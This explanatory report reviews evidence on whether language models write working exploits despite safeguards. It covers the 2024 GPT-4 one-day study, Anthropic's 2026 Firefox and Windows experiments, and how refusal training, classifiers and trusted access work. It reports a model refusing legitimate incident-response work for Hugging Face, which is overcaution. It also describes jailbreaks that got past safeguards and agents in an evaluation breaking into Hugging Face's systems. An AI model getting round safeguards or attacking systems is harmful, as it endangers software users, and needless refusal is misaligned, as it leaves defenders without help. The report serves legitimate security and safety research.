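# Evidence that language models can write working exploits despite safety measures

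## Exploits, vulnerabilities and the safety layers of language models

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can then write text, including computer code. They can also read existing programs, find mistakes in them and, in a growing number of cases, write code that uses a mistake to break into a computer. The companies that offer the strongest models add measures against misuse, known as safeguards or safety layers. Much of the public evidence since 2024 concerns only whether models can write working attack code at all, not whether they do so with safeguards in place. Interpreting a case requires knowing whether the safeguards were on, what the model attacked and who checked the result.

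Most of the recent tests involve agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. The software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. Testers run agents against single programs or against cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks.

### Finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something it should not. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists well over a dozen official definitions. One describes an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that leads to unintended behaviour, and mentions CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

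An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden ability. Attackers often most want arbitrary code execution, which means running any code they like on the attacked system. A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by causing a crash, without giving an attacker control.

A vending machine can illustrate the difference between finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it. Someone who studies the wiring diagram and notices that the controller has no rule for two buttons pressed at once has found a flaw. Pressing both buttons and watching the display go dark proves the flaw, but doesn't release any products. An exploit would be a sequence of presses that makes the machine release whatever the customer chooses, and working out that sequence may take far longer than finding the flaw.

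Public discussion often treats these tasks as one. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. The group found a large advance in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose sharply when the model was released.

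The number of crashes a model produces can also far exceed the number of working exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of Anthropic's models 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a crash for 15 of the patched flaws but no complete exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it.

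Graders can automatically check the difference between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. In a parallel experiment on the Firefox browser, Xiao and colleagues accepted a crash only if the input crashed the unpatched program but not the patched one, which tied the crash to the intended flaw. For an exploit, they required the model's code to read a random secret from a file that ordinary web code cannot reach.

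How much an exploit achieves depends on the defences around the program. A sandbox confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the machine. Browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the code behind a page usually still has to escape it. Anthropic said that some early Firefox exploits by its Claude models worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections, and that Firefox's full set of defences would have limited their effect. But sandbox escapes do exist, and Anthropic called an exploit like Claude's one necessary component of a complete attack.

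### Zero-days, N-days and the time it takes to patch

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so victims have no patch to install. The term also refers to an exploit for such a vulnerability. NIST defines a zero-day attack similarly and includes flaws in hardware. An N-day, or one-day, is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed.

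Xiao and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch points to the flaw. A specialist can compare the program before and after and see what the maker changed. That work used to be slow, which protected people who had not yet updated. WannaCry, the malware that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

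The patch gap is the period in which a fix is public but many systems still lack it. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself, but for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release that carried it to users. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's devices and does not force a restart until day 11.

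Ordinary organisations are slower still. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecom company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which put the median time to patch a vulnerability fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports from the same study that exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of incidents, compared with 13% for stolen passwords. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, so slow patching was already a serious problem before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

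Faster exploit writing makes delays in patching more dangerous. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), organisations may now have hours instead of days or weeks to patch an affected system, and Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026. An AI-written exploit for an old, public flaw can therefore do real damage, even though it is weak evidence that a model can discover new ones.

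### The four safety layers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put several safety layers between the model and a person who wants an exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, describes refusal training, classifiers, enforcement against accounts and restricted access. Anthropic lists nearly the same measures for its public model Claude Fable 5.

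Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For agents, the training has to cover actions as well as answers, so OpenAI uses simulated working environments, some based on real usage. A model trained this way can consider the whole conversation and refuse before it writes any code. But it cannot verify who the user is, and it usually cannot see what the same person asked for elsewhere. Refusal training is also the most direct target of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI expects that any model of this type will have some universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of prohibited request, and says it aims to make them hard to discover.

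A classifier is a separate system that checks requests, answers or a model's internal activity and can block them. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to find those that touch on cybersecurity or biology. A slower model then reasons about which threat category the response falls into and blocks high-risk responses. In some higher-risk settings, another classifier tracks the numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. If those patterns suggest harmful output, the system pauses the text, runs a further check, and resumes or blocks it.

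Because a classifier is separate from the model, an input that fools the model does not necessarily fool the classifier. But the classifier has to decide quickly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that must process trillions of tokens (word fragments) without adding much computation or blocking harmless work. A classifier that judges a single exchange can also miss a harmful project whose parts each look acceptable.

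Account monitoring uses a longer record of activity. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal conduct that looks wrong only in aggregate. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and in certain cases to human reviewers. It may then restrict, suspend or ban the account. Much of this happens after the model has answered. It also relies on knowing which activity belongs to which person, which is hard when someone uses several accounts or when one business account serves thousands of customers. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", although it lets such businesses label their traffic by end user.

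A trusted-access programme restricts a model's most dangerous cyber abilities to users the developer has vetted in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, has three tiers and still monitors its members by default. Through vetting, the developer learns something about the person making the request. Vetting can miss a thief who takes over an approved account or an approved user who goes beyond the agreed work, and OpenAI plans for both.

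All four layers change over time. New jailbreaks appear and developers fix old ones, so a test result describes the safeguards on the day of the test. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, calls measures that keep the other safeguards effective after launch "maintenance safeguards".

### Why defenders and attackers look alike

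Safety layers have difficulty telling attackers from defenders because both can make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who means to fix them or from an attacker looking for a way in. Security teams also write exploits to learn whether a flaw is serious and which flaws to repair first, and companies hire testers to break into their systems. This is the dual-use problem, and Anthropic writes that "All security capabilities are dual use".

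Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Security professionals do this work daily, and it differs from crime only in who does it and with whose permission. Low-risk dual uses help defenders more than attackers, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic aims to block prohibited and high-risk dual uses and to allow benign ones.

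Vulnerability finding falls into more than one class. Anthropic permits searches for flaws that other widely available models can also find, because it believes defenders gain more from fixing them than attackers gain from knowing about them. It tries to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts could identify, and it blocks automatic exploit generation altogether. Part of this boundary depends on what competing models can do, so it will shift as they improve.

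A classifier cannot reliably confirm that a user has permission. To compensate, Anthropic uses what it calls a "safety margin", blocking many harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for earlier models. This extra blocking hinders defenders. In 2026 OpenAI agents that were running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to combat the attack, but the models refused, and the company turned to an open-source Chinese model. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use for Fable 5, so by that standard the refusal was a false alarm.

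Trusted-access programmes are the developers' main remedy, but they make the evidence harder to interpret. In a demonstration by OpenAI, the default version of its GPT-5.5 model declined to write an exploit for a known vulnerability and offered defensive help instead, while the version for vetted users wrote the exploit. An exploit written by GPT-5.5 therefore does not prove that a safeguard failed, because OpenAI may have intended the model to write it for a vetted user.

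### Four kinds of evidence

A safeguards-off test runs a model with some or all safety layers disabled to measure what the model can do. Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's public models in this way. Developers have good reason to run such tests, since a refusal would hide an ability they need to know about in case the safeguards fail. The configuration can decide the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its capability results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access that vetted users get, not the default public version. In the system card, that access raised the model's completion rate on proof-of-concept exploit tasks from 2.4% to 92%. The break-in at Hugging Face is also mainly evidence of this kind. The victim was real, but the agents were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented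 the incident.

Safeguards-on tests measure what the safety layers stop when the model is set up as the public gets it. The AI Security Institute treats this as separate from measuring capability. It advises developers to state first what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, and to have outsiders gather or assess the evidence. Some results that look like tests of the whole system cover only part of it. For example, OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service, which makes attacks easier than they would be in practice. Its internal red-teamers, the staff who attack the system to find weaknesses, also had an advantage because they could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. If testers with such access find nothing, that is stronger evidence than the same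 result from outsiders, though its strength still depends on how hard they tried.

Misuse of a protected service occurs when a real attacker gets harmful help from a model despite the developer's safeguards. Such cases are more direct evidence than any laboratory result, but they are harder to check than most. The developer usually holds the records and chooses what to publish, and it can report only the misuse it noticed. A report also has to show what the model contributed, because attackers use models for phishing messages and routine scripts as well as exploits.

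The remaining kind of evidence comes from models that run outside the developer's controls. Most of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The download includes the model's refusal training but not the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or access rules. An exploit from such a model shows what people can obtain in practice, but there may have been very little protection to bypass.

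Only misuse of a protected service and tests with safeguards on directly show whether models write exploits despite safety layers. Open-weight models and tests with safeguards off show how much harm the layers must prevent and what an attacker can get by avoiding them. Each case below, beginning with a 2024 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4, fits one or two of these categories.

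## The 2024 GPT-4 study and the dispute over it

In early 2024 Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and several collaborators published two experiments in which agents attacked software without human help. GPT-4 was the strongest of the ten models they tried. In the second experiment, it successfully exploited 87% of the real vulnerabilities tested, a figure that people still quote. The result started a dispute over whether GPT-4 had worked out the exploits or looked them up.

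### The test websites of February 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built websites containing 15 flaws of well-known types. An agent had ten minutes per attempt to reach a goal, such as stealing private user data. The researchers did not tell it which flaw to look for, but they gave it six public documents on web hacking. GPT-4 reached the goal for 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts. GPT-3.5 managed one, and eight open-source models managed none. The researchers then tested the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data.

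Chris Rohlf replied the same month in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). Rohlf, who had tested web applications earlier in his career, pointed out that ordinary security tools had automated such attacks for years. The study did not compare GPT-4 with any of these tools, so it was unclear whether the model gave an attacker an advantage.

### Fifteen public vulnerabilities

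*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) moved on to flaws in real software. The researchers needed to rebuild each vulnerable program in an isolated environment, which ruled out closed-source software. They also dropped open-source flaws they could not reproduce, for instance because a component was missing or the description was too vague. That left 14 flaws with CVE numbers. They added one from a 2017 academic paper because it was complex and severe. Thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Thirteen of the 15 flaws were in websites or web software, and eight were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

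The harness was 91 lines of code. It gave the model a browser, web search, a command line, a file editor and a way to run programs. The agent could also fetch the CVE description of the flaw. The researchers prompted it to be creative and not to give up, and they checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

| Test | Flaws exploited within five attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
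| GPT-4 with the CVE description | 13 of 15 (87%) | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0.2% to 32% |
| Each of the nine other models, with the description | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0% to 22% |

GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws. In one case, the agent could not navigate the program's interface. In the other, the detailed description of the flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

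An attempt cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for the web pages and logs that GPT-4 had to read. Since 40% of attempts succeeded, the authors divided $3.52 by 0.4 to get $8.80 per exploit. They estimated $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed half hour, and the $8.80 leaves out the work of building the agent and checking its results. The authors offer the numbers only as estimates.

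### What 13 out of 15 can support

One more failure would have lowered the headline rate from 87% to 80%. The intervals in the table, calculated here with the exact binomial method, show how much chance could have moved the results. They treat the 15 flaws as a random sample, but the authors kept only flaws they could reproduce, which may be easier to exploit than the rest. The uncertainty about the success rate for public vulnerabilities in general is therefore wider than 60% to 98%. The evidence that the CVE description helped is much stronger, because the intervals with and without it do not overlap.

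The 87% rate also includes flaws that were exploited in only one of five attempts. The success rate for single attempts was 40%. Five independent attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, so the two figures are compatible. The higher rate is more relevant to an attacker who can try again. Rohlf noted in February that websites log failed attempts, but that a site open to the internet often receives tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes.

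The other models' zero scores are weaker evidence than they look. The authors thought these models were much worse at using tools, so the models may have failed for that reason rather than for lack of security knowledge. The Register reported that the group had no access to Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's main commercial rivals. The study also tested two existing security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, which scored zero too. These results only partly answer Rohlf's request for a comparison, because the authors could not run the tools on several of the flaws and said that neither can exploit a flaw autonomously.

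Press coverage left out most of these limits. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) extended the result to "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems". TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* called publicly disclosed flaws zero-days. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cited the 87% figure without mentioning that it came from 15 cases.

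### GPT-4's safeguards

The researchers used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary interface for developers. They mention no special access and no disabled safeguards, so they apparently tested the model as OpenAI sold it, with its safeguards on. But they did not design the experiment to measure those safeguards. They do not say whether GPT-4 ever refused, or whether OpenAI took any action against their account. They treat methods of removing a model's protections as a separate line of research.

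Still, 40% of attempts ended in a working attack, so any protections OpenAI had did not reliably stop this use. In February, Fang and colleagues had stated more directly that OpenAI's public interfaces did not block the autonomous hacking. These findings are evidence about the safeguards of early 2024, before developers added the cyber classifiers and vetting now used for the strongest models.

It is unclear whether the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for an exploit, which would show a lack of protection, or had to overcome refusals with a jailbreak. They withheld the prompt on ethical grounds and because OpenAI had asked them not to release it, though they offered it to others on request. The same group used prompts worded to prevent refusals in a later study, but this does not establish what the April 2024 prompt contained.

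OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was always working to make its systems more robust against abuse, according to Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*. Kang suggested offering the public a limited model and authorised developers a less restricted one. OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted-access programmes on much the same principle.

### Rohlf's objections

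Rohlf (2024) responded to the April study ten days after its release with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He accepted that GPT-4 was useful for automation but denied that the experiment showed a model generating exploits by itself.

He called the 15 flaws a very small subset of the thousands reported every year, and suspected that choosing easily reproduced flaws made the result misleading. Both points are valid. He also wrote that most of the flaws were simple, with public exploits no longer than a few lines of code. This is a fair description of the test set, which contained nothing like a modern browser or operating-system kernel. But a few of the attacks took persistence, and one successful run against a WordPress plugin needed 100 steps, 70 of them just to navigate the site.

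Rohlf also objected to the secrecy. Outsiders could not verify the result without the prompt, the code or the model's outputs, and he doubted that publishing them would endanger anyone. His complaint about verification is sound, since only the authors judged whether the attacks had worked. His doubt about the danger is less convincing, because a prompt that gets a model to attack software could be reused against other targets. OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep it private even if every exploit in the study was already public.

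Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM, also had doubts. He regarded language models as a "co-pilot" that needs human instruction, and wondered whether the agent had really worked without any human intervention.

### Did GPT-4 reason or retrieve?

Rohlf's most serious objection was that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from their entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database and often the first result in a Google search. Kang's group had told The Register that its agents could follow links in CVE descriptions, so GPT-4 may have found finished exploits and merely run them.

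A model can retrieve an exploit from its training data or the web instead of writing one. The study provided good evidence against retrieval from training data. GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that, and the agent exploited nine of those 11. But this does not rule out a web search. The drop from 13 successes to one without the description does not rule it out either, because a description both explains where the flaw is and provides a name to search for.

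Another result from the April paper supports Rohlf. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of the five. Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but if GPT-4 could exploit most flaws once it knew what they were, it should have managed more than one in five. The description seems to have provided more than the identity of the flaw, perhaps technical detail or a path to a published exploit. Five cases are too few to be sure, and Fang and colleagues suspect that limits on how much text GPT-4 could process at once also hindered the agent.

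In a small test of his own, Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw and no way to search. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This supports his explanation for that flaw, but he does not report giving the model tools or repeated attempts. He showed only that the agent could have copied exploits. Its search history would have settled whether it did, but the authors did not publish it.

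The closest thing to a reply from Kang's group is a follow-up experiment. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) used a team of GPT-4 agents in which a planner directed specialists in different types of attack. They chose 14 web flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, withheld the descriptions and made sure the agents did not search for the flaws online. The flaws were N-days standing in for zero-days, because they were public but unknown to the model. The agents exploited 42% of the flaws (about six of the 14) within five attempts, and succeeded in 18% of single attempts.

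Four of the 14 flaws had also been in the April 2024 set. The first agent had used a description to exploit the one in flusity, a program for managing websites, and the team exploited it without a description. The first agent had also exploited the one in alf.io, a ticket-booking system, but the team failed because the attack depended on an address that appeared nowhere on the website. So GPT-4 could sometimes work out an attack without a published exploit, but sometimes needed information it could not find itself.

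The researchers also gave each specialist agent general documents about its type of attack. Without these, the success rate for single attempts fell by about half. When they replaced GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the team of agents did slightly worse. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the target. Zhu and colleagues also recorded refusals, which the 2024 papers had not. o3 refused 2.9% of requests after the researchers changed the prompt, and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 31%.

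The cleanest way to rule out copying is to test models on a flaw for which no exploit exists. In January 2026, Sean Heelan reported such a test in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, using a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. Two agents built working exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error, usually in less than an hour. They could still draw on general techniques from their training.

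Human experts also rely on known techniques. In an April 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which describes finding flaws as matching code against known types of bug and then working out whether an attacker can reach them. Willison thus points to applying an old method to a new target as a middle ground between copying an exploit and inventing one.

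The distinction matters less for the danger from N-days, because a real attacker can also search the web. An agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it and runs it without supervision could help people who lack the skill to do so themselves. Kang himself told Dark Reading that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do".

Rohlf's criticisms of the April paper have held up better than his wider conclusions. He wrote that there was little evidence that models could exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities, and that it was "simply not true" that the models of the day were dangerous for cybersecurity and needed controls. The first statement was reasonable in April 2024, but it is now out of date because of Heelan's experiment and the exploits for Firefox and the Windows kernel that Anthropic obtained from its models in 2026. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability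 Reproduction* (2025) also tested agents on 80 real web flaws, compared with the April paper's 15 cases.

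## The 2026 experiments on Firefox and Windows patches

The 2024 GPT-4 study mostly used flaws in small web applications. Between March and June 2026, Anthropic published three rounds of experiments on much harder targets, first Firefox and later the Windows kernel as well. Three of its researchers worked on every round and reused some test equipment, so the results are easier to compare than most.

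### Two exploits from several hundred attempts

The series began with *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 search for old Firefox vulnerabilities. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the researchers moved on to the current version of Firefox, where any flaw the model found would be new.

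The model reported its first serious flaw after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Over two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. The reports covered 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

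The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws they had submitted and asked it to write exploits. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 in usage credits and produced two exploits. Both were crude and worked only with the browser's sandbox and some other protections removed.

Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but they thought this gap was unlikely to last very long. A month later, Anthropic reported a model that had largely closed it.

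### The same task with Mythos Preview

Anthropic turned the exploit task into a fixed test for Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes in the model's system card. The model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and had five trials per category, 250 in total. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. It ran in a test program that imitated part of the browser, again without the sandbox and other defences. A trial earned full marks for arbitrary code execution, which the model had to prove by copying a secret file, and half marks for partial control of the program.

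Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%), compared with 2 of 250 (0.8%) for Opus 4.6. They also counted 29 trials in which Mythos Preview gained partial control. They had not explicitly trained it to write exploits, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' models may also get better at writing exploits whenever they get better at programming.

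However, almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs. The model could look through all the crashes and choose the most promising, and it kept choosing those two whichever category it started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those bugs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the system card's charts, and are based on an assumed 250 trials in each version of the test. Every percentage converts to a whole number on that assumption.

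| Model | Full code execution, all bugs | At least partial control, all bugs | Full code execution, two easiest bugs removed | At least partial control, two easiest bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 38 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 210 | 11 | 213 |

Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still made partial progress in most trials but rarely finished an exploit. The figure of 181 is more relevant to an attacker who has many crashes and needs only one to work, since choosing the right bug is part of the skill. The figure of 11 is a better guide to how the model would do against a flaw it could not choose. Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6 without those two bugs, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different bugs while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

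Sonnet 4.6 performed better without the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the bugs as the best candidates but wasted its effort on them because it could not turn them into exploits.

Later models have come close to a perfect score on this test. Anthropic repeated it in June with the same harness for every model and safeguards turned off. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials, close to its April result, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, and the new Claude Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Later in the year, Anthropic reported 245 successes out of 250 for Mythos 5.1 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. It did not report how these models performed without the two easiest bugs, so their scores may also depend heavily on those bugs.

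### From a patch to an exploit

Someone who wants to exploit an N-day usually starts with a patch instead of a collection of crashes. In April, Carlini and colleagues tried something similar by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. But the flaws dated from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers acknowledged that the model might have already known about them.

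Rohlf's main objection to the GPT-4 study was that the agent could have found a finished exploit online. That objection does not apply to the June study by Xiao and colleagues, because the agents had no internet access in either the Firefox or the Windows tests. All 21 Windows flaws also became public after the models' training data ended.

For Firefox, the researchers chose 18 patches to the JavaScript engine. Each agent received the change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for the patch and withheld the description of the flaw. They gave each of six models three attempts at each patch.

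Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The agents had to work from the compiled program, an approximate reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. All 21 flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more control over it. To succeed, an exploit had to reach SYSTEM, an account with full control of the machine.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows kernel |
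|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Patches with a proof of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first proof of concept | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the last proof of concept | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. The gap between the models was smaller for proofs of concept, with 14 from Mythos Preview and 11 from Opus 4.8. But Mythos Preview was more consistent. When the researchers gave three of the models 50 attempts at each patch, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did this for only one.

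On Windows, only Mythos Preview completed any exploits. The 18 proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each, which is about what each of Opus 4.6's crude Firefox exploits had cost in March. The Windows exploits, however, worked on a running copy of Windows Server 2025 and had to overcome the kernel's protections.

### Human help and the historical comparison

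Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview worked without human help once a run had started. Before that, people had chosen flaws that a program could grade, collected the files and built the harness. Reconstructing the Windows code took another two hours of computing, which the published times exclude. An attacker would have to do similar work, but could reuse most of it for later patches.

Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", but their results do not quite support this. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and that figure counts only the fastest successful attempt for each flaw, as if all the attempts had run in parallel. The study also did not test whether a novice could build the harness.

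Even so, the times are much shorter than the two weeks to two months that the researchers cite for Citrix Bleed and WannaCry.

The comparison makes the model look better than it should for two reasons. First, WannaCry's two months ended with a worldwide attack, while the laboratory timing ended with a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Second, the historical cases include only flaws that somebody exploited, while Mythos Preview failed on 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches. For the flaws it could exploit, though, the model completed in hours what had been one of the slowest steps.

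### Missing defences

None of Anthropic's Firefox exploits from these three rounds would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. The June study again tested only the JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits required an account on the machine, so an attacker would first have needed another way to get access.

Evidence from April was mixed on whether models could get past a sandbox. Carlini and colleagues described working with Mythos Preview on a browser attack that escaped the sandbox and reached the operating system. But the system card reports that outside testers found the model could not discover any new exploit in a properly configured and fully patched sandbox.

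Two results from October make the missing sandbox less reassuring. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model's attack that escaped the sandbox of an ordinary copy of Chrome after one visit to a web page. Google has since fixed the flaws. Anthropic said the work needed little human involvement but, as The Hacker News points out, did not explain what people did at each step.

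*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the other result, from tests that Epoch AI, rather than Anthropic, ran on complete Firefox releases. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, compromised all six versions tested, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

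### A developer testing its own model

Anthropic chose the flaws, built and ran the tests, and published the results. It has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable, and an interest in showing that it takes their dangers seriously. Mozilla's fixes confirm that the Firefox flaws were real, but not how often the models exploited them.

The grading left fairly little room for judgement, because an exploit passed only if it read the secret file. On Windows, the graders rebuilt each submitted exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating. The choice of targets is harder to check, and a different set of patches could have produced a higher or lower success rate.

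Outside evidence supports the general conclusion more than the exact numbers. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including several run by the AI Security Institute, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the improvement is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they used an earlier, weaker version of Anthropic's model.

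### What the safeguards would have stopped

None of the three rounds tested safeguards. Xiao and colleagues turned off the safeguards on the public models, and Mythos Preview was available only to vetted partners, mainly through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Classifiers monitored the partners' use but did not block anything, because the partners needed the model for security work.

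In one test in Anthropic's June system card, an automated attacker tried to get public models to complete short offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had designed the tasks to be within reach of its weaker models, so these rates do not measure how often the attacker could have obtained an exploit as difficult as those for Windows.

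Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, found a jailbreak that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Its experts had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and still needed five days to adapt it to the final version. This result is better evidence that models can write exploits despite safety measures than any of the 181 successes in April, but it is a single case.

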